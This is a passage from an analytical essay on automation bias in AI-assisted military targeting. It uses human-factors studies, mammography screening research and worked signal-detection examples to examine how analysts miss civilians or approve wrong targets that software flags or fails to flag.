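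Distrust of the machine, or aversion, can also cause deaths, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin classify the Vincennes shootdown as a case of it. Aversion prevents a mistaken strike when the machine wrongly identifies a weapons store, but can cause one when it correctly reports that civilians are present.

People who have both sides of the evidence, a little time and a clear idea of the stakes often weigh the sources sensibly, and sometimes distrust the software. The evidence as a whole therefore does not support a general human tendency to believe computers over other sources. Commission errors seem more likely when people see the cue first, are busy and have found few faults in earlier checks. These conditions are more typical of a targeting cell with a long list of nominations than of a survey. No experiment here tested experienced analysts under those conditions, so this remains an inference.

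### When the second source repeats the first

All the explanations so far assume that checking would reveal the mistake. The students in Skitka's study had gauges that were always right and did not depend on the aid. But an analyst's second source may come from the same data as the label, and then even a careful check will seem to confirm a wrong label.

In a hypothetical set of 100 nominations, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. An independent image supports 90% of the correct nominations and 20% of the wrong ones. If the analyst approves only the nominations the image supports, 72 correct and four wrong ones remain, so about 5% of the approved targets are wrong. If the second source is instead a report summarising the intercepted message on which the label was based, it agrees with the label every time, and the analyst approves all 20 wrong nominations.

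| What the analyst checks against | Correct nominations supported (of 80) | Wrong nominations supported (of 20) | Share of supported nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent image | 72 | 4 | 5% |
| An image that repeats half of the label's errors | 72 | 12 | 14% |
| A summary of the same intercepted message | 80 | 20 | 20% |

The middle row shows a case in which the image misleads the analyst in the same way as the label for ten of the wrong nominations and is independent of the label for the other ten. A camouflage net, for example, might fool both the software and the analyst. This partial overlap is probably common, and it is hard to spot because analysts do catch some mistakes by checking the image.

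An analyst who mistakes the summary for an independent source will believe that about 5% of the approved targets are wrong when the true figure is 20%. The check leaves the list unchanged but makes the analyst more confident in it. Counting sources is also a poor test of a target, because a transcript, a risk score, a profile and an intelligence report in the same file may all rest on one mistranslated sentence.

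The fictional case of Christo, in Airwars' account of an AI-assisted strike, shows how people can act on a wrong cue. His risk score seems to rest on the same calls and trips that the analyst sees when reviewing it. The analyst can use them to check that the software counted correctly, but not to tell whether Christo was calling a commander or a cousin. Only someone who knew Christo, or knew what was said on the phone, could tell.

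The drone footage later in the story is new, independent information, but the analyst sees it after the software has classed Christo as a member of an armed group. That classification influences the analyst, who therefore interprets boxes that might otherwise look like groceries as military supplies. A second analyst who viewed the footage without knowing the software's score would provide a better check.

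Real targeting systems may have the same weakness. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* reports a Human Rights Watch analysis of Israeli military publications, which describe linking people to armed groups through shared chat groups or frequent changes of phone or address. Lavender's exact inputs are not public, but if a system used such patterns, an analyst checking a displaced man's phone records would find that he had changed phones several times. The conclusion drawn from this accurate record would be wrong, since people who flee their homes often change phones.

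When the software shows an analyst the inputs behind a recommendation, the analyst can spot a false input, such as a phone that belongs to someone else, but gets no evidence from outside the system. Several accurate inputs can make a wrong label more persuasive, particularly to an analyst who needs only one matching item to accept it.

Access to the underlying intelligence may not solve this either. In a paper summarised in Asharq Al-Awsat's newspaper article *دراسة إسرائيلية*, Yagil Levy and a colleague at the Open University of Israel argue that decision-makers who can see the raw intelligence still cannot reconstruct why the system marked a particular target. An analyst in that position can't tell which items in the file contributed to the label, and so doesn't know which would count as a second source.

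## Why do people miss what the machine does not flag?

An analyst can question a wrong label because it appears on the screen. When software misses a family, nothing appears, and someone will find them only by looking where there is no alert. Students in Skitka's simulator overlooked far more events when they had an aid that usually announced them, but researchers could not tell why from counting button presses.

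An analyst might never look at the family's building, or might see a figure in a doorway and mistake it for a shadow. The analyst might also notice washing on a line, wonder about it, and drop the thought because the system would surely have flagged anyone living there. In each case the strike is approved, and a log of approvals doesn't show which of these errors occurred.

An eye tracker can distinguish overlooking something from failing to recognise it. *Errors in visual search* uses one to study how cues reduce errors in tasks such as finding a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. People who missed the T had overlooked it if their gaze never came near it, and had probably failed to recognise it if their gaze landed close to it. The paper considers cues that surround every place where the target could be, so a person who follows them looks everywhere that matters, whereas a targeting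 system marks a few places, and an analyst who follows its alerts may look only at those.

### Where cues send the eyes

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, tested the effect of such selective cues on eight military and eight civilian participants. In a virtual-reality room that showed 270 degrees of hilly terrain, the participants searched for hidden tanks, soldiers and land mines while also monitoring a display. For half the targets, an arrow pointed toward the target and turned into a lock-on mark once the target came into view. Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device, and the participants knew that reporting it took priority over reporting the ordinary targets.

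The arrows helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from the device. People also detected expected targets more often than unexpected ones, regardless of priority. If analysts behave the same way, telling them that civilians matter most may do little to help them notice civilians in a picture where they expect a launcher.

The design of the arrow made some difference. One version stayed in the centre of the participant's view wherever they turned. In the other, the arrow sat at the edge of the view and the lock-on mark lay over the target in the terrain. People noticed the device more often with the second version, perhaps because following it kept their eyes on the terrain rather than the symbol. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that people were also more likely to notice an unexpected target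 beside a cued one when the cues were only partly reliable.

More recent work gives the effect weaker support. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments, using a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving virtual-reality scene. People searched for a routine target, which was sometimes cued, and a less expected, high-priority target, which never was. Cues made the search more efficient, but people tended to follow them blindly when they were wrong. Warden reports only "a trend" towards missing the high-priority target. The evidence that people follow wrong cues is therefore firmer than the evidence that cues make them miss other things. The 1998 experiment also had only 16 participants, so the size of the effect in a targeting cell is unknown.

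### A search that stops early

A cue also changes how long people search. Warden sets out a simple model of unaided search, in which a person inspects objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. If there are *N* objects, each takes time *t* to inspect, and responding takes time *a*, then:

- finding a target that is present takes *a* + *tN*/2 on average, because the person will typically have inspected half the objects;
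- establishing that no target is present takes *a* + *tN*, because the person has to inspect them all;
- finding a target with a perfect cue takes *a* + *t*.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 people look for one object among 48 in a room. If each object took half a second to inspect and the response took one second, finding the object would take about 13 seconds on average without a cue and 1.5 seconds with a perfect one. Being sure it was absent would take 25 seconds. Real savings are smaller but still attractive, and in an earlier headset study that Warden cites, perfect cues saved 3.28 seconds on average.

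Suppose an analyst is looking at 48 buildings, one of which hides a launcher while another shelters a family. Without a cue, the analyst inspects half the buildings on average before finding the launcher, so there is a 50% chance of having inspected the family's building too. Searching for the launcher therefore also means checking some of the buildings for civilians, even though nobody planned it. With a cue on the launcher, the analyst inspects only one building, and the chance of coming across the family falls to almost nothing unless someone starts a separate search for people.

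Stopping at the first find makes sense when looking for one thing, but less so when a picture may hold several things that matter. Establishing that no civilians are there is the slowest kind of search in the model because the analyst must inspect every building. At ten seconds each, all 48 buildings would take eight minutes. The analyst in Airwars' fictional case had three minutes, enough to inspect 18. The model gives only a rough account of how search time is spent, since people's eyes go quickly to bright or moving things and skip blank walls.

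People are also poor judges of whether they have finished searching. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* reviews evidence that they remember poorly which areas they have searched, and often look at the same item repeatedly before finding a simple target. In one experiment it describes, people examined a scene for three seconds, then tried to mark where their eyes had rested, and did no better than when they were guessing. An analyst could therefore sincerely report having checked a whole street when they had missed part of it. As the paper's title indicates, simple feedback on people's eye movements did not help.

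Monitoring gets harder when there is rarely anything to find. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a well-documented tendency to miss a high proportion of targets that seldom appear. After scanning the unmarked parts of many images and finding nobody, an analyst has some reason to scan the next one less carefully. Eventually the analyst stops scanning those parts, even if they would agree that someone should.

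### Mammograms without marks

Breast screening is the closest well-studied parallel to an analyst reviewing images that software has marked. Computer-aided detection (CAD) programs mark suspicious-looking areas of a breast X-ray, or mammogram, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers do when the program fails to mark a cancer.

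Researchers gave 20 British film readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, along with the program's output. Without warning the readers, they had chosen cases so that the program missed 20 of the 30 cancers, about twice its usual miss rate. The readers recalled only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To find out whether the cases were unusually hard, the researchers then gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the program, who recalled 68%.

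| What the program did with the cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with the program | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Put marks only in the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Put no marks on the images | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The gap was widest for images with no marks at all. Readers may have taken a clean printout to mean there was nothing to study, whereas even misplaced marks gave them some reason to study the film.

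The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. They could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they designed the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with the program were radiologists, against six of the 19 without it. The readers with the program also recalled somewhat fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women, so as a group they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. The nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers, which was not statistically significant, is a rough measure of this reluctance. Subtracting it probably overcorrects, since the program may have caused some of the reluctance, but it still leaves a gap of 16 points for the images without marks, though only four for those with misplaced marks.

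The researchers asked six senior readers to review the cancers, knowing where each tumour was, and then set aside six cancers as probably undetectable. On the remaining cancers that the program had not marked, readers using the program were right 33% of the time and readers without it 54%. But two cancers that nobody using the program recalled were recalled by six and four of the readers without it, although the senior readers expected almost no one to find them. Any recall of a woman with cancer counted as correct, whatever had prompted it, so the unaided readers may have scored higher partly because they were readier to recall people when in doubt. This readiness would be useful in targeting too, because an analyst who pauses over a building for the wrong reason may still notice that a family is inside.

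In a larger trial, from which Alberdi and colleagues drew their readers, there was no such harm on average. Fifty readers saw 180 cases both with and without the program's marks, in random order, and the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers or healthy women they recalled. The program missed roughly 30% of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that readers changed their decision on a case between the two viewings about 28% of the time. With the program, readers moved towards the right answer on healthy cases they had been unsure about, but not on cancers. Some of the changes were probably random, since experts often disagree with their own earlier decisions. But the pattern suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, which the program's designers had not intended.

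*The message matters* brings together results from several such experiments, including work by Drew and colleagues and by Kunar and colleagues. Compared with having no aid, people miss fewer of the cancers that the program marks and more of those it doesn't. An average over all cases can hide the harm to patients whose cancers the program missed, because the gains on marked cancers offset the extra misses.

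### Overlooked, or seen and explained away

Alberdi and colleagues give two possible explanations for why readers using the program recalled fewer of the cancers it had not marked. Readers may have paid less attention to images without marks, or stopped searching them too soon. Or they may have seen something odd but decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. The researchers say they have reason to believe the second happened in some cases, but the study recorded readers' decisions, not their eye movements.

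An army needs to know whether its analysts overlook evidence or see it and dismiss it, because the remedies differ. If they overlook the building next door, giving them more time or making them search it might help. An analyst who saw the washing line and dismissed it has already searched, and needs to know whether the software could have detected the people who hung the washing.

Kunar's experiments suggest that at least part of the harm occurs during the search. In one, some participants saw the program's marks along with the image, while others searched the image before seeing the marks. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and did not raise more false alarms. If the program had only led people to dismiss cancers they had already found, seeing its marks later should have been just as harmful. In another experiment, participants could choose whether to use the program,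 and few did.

Warnings can also help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told some participants about the program's benefits and others about its drawbacks, which made no difference. A stronger warning with fuller instructions did reduce over-reliance, and a third experiment with rarer cancers gave a similar result. Skitka, by contrast, found that training about automation bias had no measurable effect on omission errors. The findings may not conflict, because Kunar and Watson use "over-reliance" for both the extra misses and the extra false alarms that a wrong program causes, and the warning may have reduced one more than the other. The tasks also differ. A person reading a mammogram can look over the rest of a single picture before answering, whereas Skitka's students had to keep scanning their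 gauges throughout a flight. Reviewing a satellite image is more like reading a mammogram, while watching a live drone feed is more like monitoring those gauges.

According to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, many studies report how software changes accuracy and reading time, but few measure how it changes the way people search. The paper notes that if the software's marks are visible from the start, they may alter a reader's strategy, while marks that appear afterwards leave room for the reader's habitual search. Eye tracking can measure how much of the image a reader covers and how long they look at an abnormality. Targeting researchers could take the same measurements to learn whether analysts ever look at the buildings around the target.

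### What silence is worth

It is often reasonable to rely on the absence of a flag. If a good detector has searched a site in good conditions and found nobody, the site is less likely to hold civilians than it was before the search, and an analyst should take that into account.

Suppose civilians are present at 200 of the 1,000 sites on a list. A detector flags 85% of the sites with civilians (170) and 5% of the sites without them (40). That leaves 790 unflagged sites, 30 of which have civilians. The chance that civilians are present is therefore 3.8% at an unflagged site, compared with 20% across the whole list.

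As a formula, if *p* is the share of sites with civilians, *h* the share of those sites that the detector flags, and *f* the share of empty sites that it flags, the chance that a silent site has civilians is

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If the civilians are indoors, the detector can't see them through the roofs in its aerial images, so it flags only 5% of the occupied sites, the same as its rate for empty ones. It misses 190 of the 200 occupied sites and leaves 950 sites unflagged in total. An unflagged site therefore has a 20% chance (190 out of 950) of containing civilians, the same as before the detector was used.

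| Where the civilians are (1,000 sites, 200 with civilians) | Occupied sites flagged | Silent sites | Silent sites with civilians | Chance of civilians at a silent site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view at every occupied site | 170 | 790 | 30 | 3.8% |
| In view at half of them, indoors at the rest | 90 | 870 | 110 | 12.6% |
| Indoors at every occupied site | 10 | 950 | 190 | 20% |
| Anywhere, and nobody ran the detector | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

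The last two rows give the same chance, so for finding these civilians, a search that could not have detected them is no more useful than no search. Yet an unflagged site looks the same to an analyst in all four rows.

It is therefore reasonable to trust the absence of a flag only where the detector could have seen the people. That depends on the detection rate *h*, which changes with the weather, the time of day, the sensor and what people are doing. If developers tested the detector only on people in streets and courtyards, the 85% figure may not apply to people indoors. Families have good reason to stay inside during a bombardment, so the figure may be least accurate then, when the army most needs it.

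The mammogram readers may have been misled in a similar way. In each set of cases in the earlier trial, the program left one or two cancers and between six and eleven healthy cases unmarked, so at most a quarter of unmarked cases were cancers, and possibly as few as one in twelve. In the later study, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, or one in three. The readers had learned how far to trust an unmarked case under the old conditions, and nobody told them that the conditions had changed. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, when it had missed 20 in a set of 60 cases instead of about five. Five found its marks more useful this time because there were fewer distracting ones.

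Alberdi and colleagues suggest that relying on the absence of marks can be rational, especially when a program marks too much. In the example, if the detector flagged half of the empty sites instead of 5%, an alert would raise the chance of civilians only from 20% to 30%, but the absence of an alert would still lower it to 7%. An analyst who gave little weight to alerts and much more to their absence would be using the detector sensibly, provided any people at the site were in view.

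Among the same readers, those with the program correctly judged 94% of healthy cases on unmarked images, compared with 88% for those without it. If 1,000 unmarked mammograms included five cancers (an invented figure), these readers' results would mean about 60 fewer healthy women recalled and roughly one more cancer missed. A screening service could defend that trade-off. For an army, the equivalent would be 60 fewer pauses and one more strike on an occupied building, which seems much harder to defend when a pause takes only a few minutes.

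People seem to use a program's error rates unevenly. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* asked radiologists to judge the probability of cancer from a program's finding and its error rates. The radiologists took the false alarm rate into account when the program found cancer, but not when it found none. In the targeting example, ignoring that rate at a silent site would be a modest mistake, since a tenfold rise in false alarms moves the chance of a target there from 3.8% to 7%. Ignoring the miss rate would be far worse. But an army that reports its software's performance as "95% of empty sites correctly left alone" gives analysts the less useful number for judging a silent site.

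Several scans that find nobody can mislead people more than a single scan can. Suppose a drone passes over a house three times and the detector flags nobody. If each pass were an independent chance to see people in the open, the probability that civilians were present would fall from 20% to about 0.1%. But if any family there would stay in the basement throughout, the detector would miss them every time and the probability would stay at 20%. A fourth pass would not change that estimate, but it could change with a different kind of source, such as a phone call to someone on the street.

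A detector that works well also makes the civilians it misses harder for people to find. When it flags 85% of occupied sites, only about one in 26 unflagged sites has civilians, so an analyst who searches them all will find no one at most of them. Kunar's results on rare targets suggest that the analyst will miss a larger share of civilians when so few sites have them. Analysts might therefore get worse at finding unflagged civilians as the software improves, although the total number missed could still fall.

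People can make these errors without being lazy. An analyst who relies on the absence of a flag where the detector works well makes an omission error if the site turns out to be one of the 30 with civilians, but the error is reasonable. Relying on the absence of a flag for a basement the sensor could not see is faulty reasoning. The person best placed to prevent it may be whoever decided that the display should leave the field blank instead of stating which rooms the sensor could see.

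## Can a system be tuned to avoid both errors?

Tuning a detection system typically reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The software usually scores each site by how closely it resembles the thing to be detected, and issues a cue when the score passes a threshold. An army that fears overlooking families can lower the threshold so that its detector flags more sites, but it will also flag more empty ones. If the army is more worried about striking bakeries, it can raise the threshold for labelling a building as military, but the software will then miss more real targets. No threshold removes both errors, because a tarpaulin in an empty courtyard may score higher than a child in deep shade.

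Signal detection theory puts numbers on this trade-off. Its measure of sensitivity, *d*′ ("d-prime"), is the gap between the average score of occupied sites and the average score of empty ones, in standard deviations. Suppose the empty sites average 0, the occupied sites average *d*′, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is *c*, then:

- the share of empty sites flagged (false alarms) is 1 − Φ(*c*);
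- the share of occupied sites not flagged (misses) is Φ(*c* − *d*′),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

With *d*′ = 2, a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms but misses 36% of the occupied sites. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 cuts the misses to 5% but raises the false alarms to 36%. At a threshold of 1, each rate is 16%. Getting both down to 5% takes a *d*′ of about 3.3, which requires better sensors or software, since moving the threshold does not change *d*′. For a family in a basement that an aerial camera can't see into, *d*′ is zero, and a detector tuned to miss 5% of such families would also flag 95% of the empty houses.

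### A strict label and a loose warning

The table shows results for two detectors with *d*′ = 2 at four thresholds. One detects weapons stores, which make up 100 of 1,000 buildings. The other detects civilians, who are present at 200 of those buildings and are all in view.

| Threshold setting | Weapons stores labelled (of 100) | Other buildings labelled (of 900) | Occupied sites flagged (of 200) | Empty sites flagged (of 800) |
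|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | 37 | 9 | 74 | 8 |
| 5% false alarms | 64 | 45 | 128 | 40 |
| 16% of each error | 84 | 143 | 168 | 127 |
| 5% misses | 95 | 325 | 190 | 289 |

With the loosest setting, 77% of the "weapons store" labels are wrong. Even with a 5% false alarm rate, 41% are wrong, because ordinary buildings are much more common than weapons stores. A label that can lead to a strike therefore needs a strict setting. But at the strictest setting, 63 weapons stores go unlabelled, and some of those weapons may kill the army's own soldiers or people it is defending.

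The loosest setting looks best for civilians because it leaves ten occupied sites unflagged, compared with 72 at the setting with 5% false alarms. But it creates more review work. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, the 479 alerts take about 80 hours, compared with 28 hours for the 168 alerts at the stricter setting.

The best threshold depends on how common the thing is and how bad each error would be. Let β be the ratio of sites without it to sites with it, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is then

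*c* = *d*′/2 + ln(β)/*d*′.

If an army considers striking the wrong building no worse than overlooking a weapons store, and there are nine other buildings for every store, β is 9 and *c* is 2.1. The software should then label under 2% of the other buildings as stores, even though it misses 54% of the stores. Most people would consider the wrong strike worse, which raises the threshold further. When the software looks for civilians instead, if missing one family is as bad as 50 needless pauses, β is 0.08 and it should flag 60% of the empty sites to keep its misses near 1%.

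These figures assume that someone acts on every cue. If a person checks the labels, the army can use a looser setting, though how much looser depends on how many wrong labels that person rejects. Because targets and civilians have opposite requirements, a single "confidence" control for the whole system is a bad idea. An officer who raised it to remove doubtful target labels would also remove doubtful civilian labels.

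### Compliance and reliance

The analysis so far assumes that the user does what the machine indicates, but in practice people adjust to the errors they see. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) introduced the distinction between compliance (acting on a cue) and reliance (not acting when there is no cue). According to *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), a rational user's compliance should depend only on how often cues are right, and their reliance only on how often the absence of a cue is right.

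In the civilian example, loosening the detector from a 5% false-alarm rate to a 5% miss rate lowers the share of alerts that are correct from 76% to 40% and raises the share of unflagged sites that are empty from 91% to 98%. A rational analyst would then take more time over each alert and rely more on the absence of one. If people behave this way, designers can predict how each setting will affect them, but if false alarms reduce people's trust in the whole system, a loose setting does more harm than the table suggests.

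Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this with people flying a simulated drone, who searched for ground targets while an alert helped them monitor the aircraft's systems. False alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that the two effects were relatively independent. In later work, they described the same data more cautiously, as a hint that false alarms also damaged reliance.

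Eye tracking made the pattern easier to see in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), in which 39 student pilots flew similar missions with ten system failures each. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. A third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and a fourth group's missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect.

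| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Ground targets spotted when not busy | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

The alert prone to false alarms sounded for nearly every failure, but busy pilots who had it caught fewer than half as many failures as pilots with no alert, because they had learned to ignore it. When it sounded, they took 16 seconds to look. Before responding, they then spent about seven seconds longer checking the gauges than pilots with a perfect alert did. Pilots whose alert erred mostly by missing failures looked promptly when it sounded. Between alerts, they watched the gauges more than pilots with no alert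 did, and seem to have spotted fewer ground targets as a result, though the difference in targets spotted was only marginally significant.

Each group had only about ten pilots, so the percentages are rough. When the pilots weren't busy, every group caught every failure. The danger of tuning a civilian detector loosely is therefore greatest in a targeting cell with a long list to get through. An analyst there who has paused for a dozen alerts over empty courtyards may approve the strike despite the thirteenth, when a family is present. Like the Vincennes crew's mistake, that would be neither of the two errors.

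### Are false alarms worse than misses?

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a joystick task and a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. Another never raised a false alarm but announced only eight failures. The first aid was right in 56% of the trials where it raised an alert, and the second was right in 56% of the trials where it stayed silent.

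The students accepted 35% of the false alarms, about eleven each, but only 5% of the misses, fewer than two each. False alarms also slowed their response to true alarms, from 0.41 seconds with a perfect aid to 1.69 seconds, whereas misses did not. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid steered worse even while it was silent, which suggests they were watching a gauge they could safely have ignored. (The printed averages for students with a perfect aid and with none appear to be swapped, but the penalty for false alarms is large either way.) False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance.

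The students knew that the aid missed most failures, and a failed gauge stayed in view for at least 18 seconds. An analyst who has been told that the software "finds civilians" has no such warning, and may have no other display that shows what the software missed. The students' results therefore don't show that people catch omissions easily.

False alarms may weaken reliance because they are more noticeable than misses, since an alarm over nothing is annoying and a miss may pass unseen. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to remove that difference. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3 after a red or green cue, and were told after every image whether they had been right. When only 75% of red cues were correct, the students gave the green cues no weight, although 90% of those were correct. When 95% of red cues were correct, they did rely on the green ones. Their compliance with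 red cues did not change with the accuracy of the green cues. The researchers suggest that people may be more afraid of missing something than of a false alarm, so any flaw in the system makes them unwilling to rely on it when it gives no alarm.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) found more support for Meyer's distinction in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*. In their experiment, 68 participants monitored a simulated drone with a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Both kinds of error reduced trust by similar amounts. Participants complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's account predicts. This is consistent with the earlier results, because false alarms could reduce reliance, but by less than misses do.

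Distrust can also spread from one machine to another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones, and an unreliable drone made them trust and use a perfectly reliable one less. If the same holds on a targeting screen, an unreliable "weapons store" label could make analysts trust a good civilian detector less. An army might then have to apply target labels more strictly, partly so that analysts keep heeding civilian warnings.

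### A gunner, ten enemies and ten civilians

Most of these experiments concern gauges, but *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) describes an experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory in which 24 students, not soldiers, looked for enemies and civilians at the same time. Each student acted as a tank gunner while also running a ground robot and answering questions over a speaker. Every 15-minute drive passed ten enemies and ten civilians. A display and a belt of vibrating pads indicated the direction of enemies only, and the students were told to find the civilians themselves.

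For half the students, the system cued all ten enemies and gave eight false alarms. For the others it cued two enemies and missed eight. Averaging over the three robot tasks gives:

| Cueing system | Enemies detected | Civilians detected |
|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 66% | 36% |
| Prone to misses | 55% | 49% |

The students whose system missed most of the enemies found more of the civilians, probably because they had to keep scanning the terrain. This should worry a commander, because a looser enemy detector finds more enemies but may lead operators to pay less attention to everyone else. The groups were small, though, and Chen and Terrence report no significant overall difference between the two systems.

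The paper instead stresses that students who rated their control of attention as good did better with the miss-prone system, while those who rated it as poor did better with the false-alarm-prone one, apparently because they relied on the system and did poorly when it was silent. The statistics support this for enemies. For civilians, the printed test value (an F of 3.6 with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom) is below the 4.5 needed for the significance the paper claims. Even so, one threshold may not suit every analyst, and asking analysts how much they trust the system would not show whom it suits, because the two groups reported similar trust.

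Some evidence also favours frequent false alarms. In a cockpit study of traffic warnings, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a system with four false alarms for every miss lowered compliance but improved pilots' accuracy and their performance on the other task. The aids' overall reliability may explain part of the disagreement between studies. The two imperfect aids in the gauge experiments and in the gunnery experiment were right only 60% of the time, and Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon which found that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. The loosest civilian detector in the example above is right at 701 of 1,000 sites, almost exactly at that limit. It would be useful only if pausing to look were quick and analysts had the time.

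### What happens as systems improve

Raising *d*′ is the only way to reduce both machine errors. With 5% false alarms, a detector misses 36% of real cases at *d*′ = 2 and 9% at *d*′ = 3. But people check a more accurate machine less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude from Lyell and Coiera's review that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, although the less accurate aids in that review also varied in accuracy, which may have kept people alert. In the eye-tracking results, too, pilots with a perfect alert spent less than half as much time on the gauges as pilots with none.

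More accurate software should still reduce the number of commission errors that get past review, even if analysts check its labels less carefully. The students in Skitka's study followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. If analysts accepted wrong target labels at the same rate, software that produced 35% fewer of them would leave no more uncaught, even if analysts stopped checking altogether. The total could grow if the army then nominated more buildings. Halving the error rate while nominating four times as many buildings would double the number of wrong labels.

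Omissions are different, because better software reduces only the misses of things it is built to detect. A launcher detector can become nearly perfect without finding any more civilians, while the analysts who use it have less reason to look for anything else. In an earlier experiment by Chen and Terrence, with cues that were always right, students found more enemies but significantly fewer of the civilians that the system did not cue.

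Armies may also use better software to employ fewer people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using a targeting system called Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 were surely not studying images, but some would have seen buildings that no one had flagged, and labeling targets more accurately does not make up for losing those people.

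## What can approving or rejecting nominations catch?

An approval step can only remove sites from the list of nominations. It can therefore stop strikes on wrong targets, but it can't recover targets missing from the list.

Suppose an area contains 100 military sites and 1,000 civilian ones. Software nominates 90 of the military sites and 50 of the civilian ones. Without review, the army would strike all 140 and miss 10 military sites. A reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 wrong nominations and 10 of the 90 right ones. The army now strikes 80 military sites and 20 civilian ones, and it misses 20 military sites instead of 10.

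This reviewer does well by laboratory standards. Skitka's students followed 65% of their aid's wrong instructions, and a reviewer who did the same would have stopped only 17 or 18 of the 50 wrong strikes. The table compares this reviewer with others who get the same list.

| Reviewer | Civilian sites struck | Military sites missed |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | 10 |
| Rejects 30 wrong and 10 right nominations | 20 | 20 |
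| Has the same skill but a stricter standard | 5 | 48 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 10 |

The third reviewer is no better than the second at telling a weapons store from a bakery, but demands more evidence before approving. This prevents 15 more wrong strikes but misses 28 more targets. The software never nominated ten of the targets, so every reviewer in the table misses at least those ten.

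If reviewers were judged only by the errors they catch, one who rejected every nomination would score best. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), a mathematical model of human checking, avoids this by holding constant the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of right nominations that the reviewer rejects. In the model, the chance of missing an error falls as the evidence becomes more precise, whether through human skill, more inspection steps or an automated checker. If the second reviewer had evidence twice as precise about each label and still rejected ten right nominations, wrong strikes would fall from 20 to about ten.

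### Civilians beside a valid target

Suppose there are civilians near 20 of the 80 military sites that the army strikes. A separate detector flags civilians at 12 of these 20 sites and misses them at eight. The reviewer searches the images without prompting and finds civilians at two of the eight, so those at the other six go unnoticed. If the detector flags only four of the 20 sites, it misses 16. A reviewer who again finds civilians at one in four of the missed sites finds them at four, and those at the other 12 go unnoticed.

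| | Detector flags 12 | Detector flags 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites where the detector is silent | 8 | 16 |
| Sites where the reviewer notices civilians anyway | 2 | 4 |
| Sites where nobody notices them | 6 | 12 |
| The same, if the reviewer also rejects all 50 wrong nominations | 6 | 12 |

The last two rows match because rejecting the nomination of a bakery has no effect on a strike against a real weapons store with a family next door. The weapons store was correctly nominated, so a reviewer who only checks whether the target is military should approve it.

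Rejection prevents a few of these strikes by accident. If a quarter of the ten military sites the reviewer wrongly rejected also had civilians nearby, those mistakes spared two or three groups of people. An army can't rely on this, since it would lose four valid targets for each group spared.

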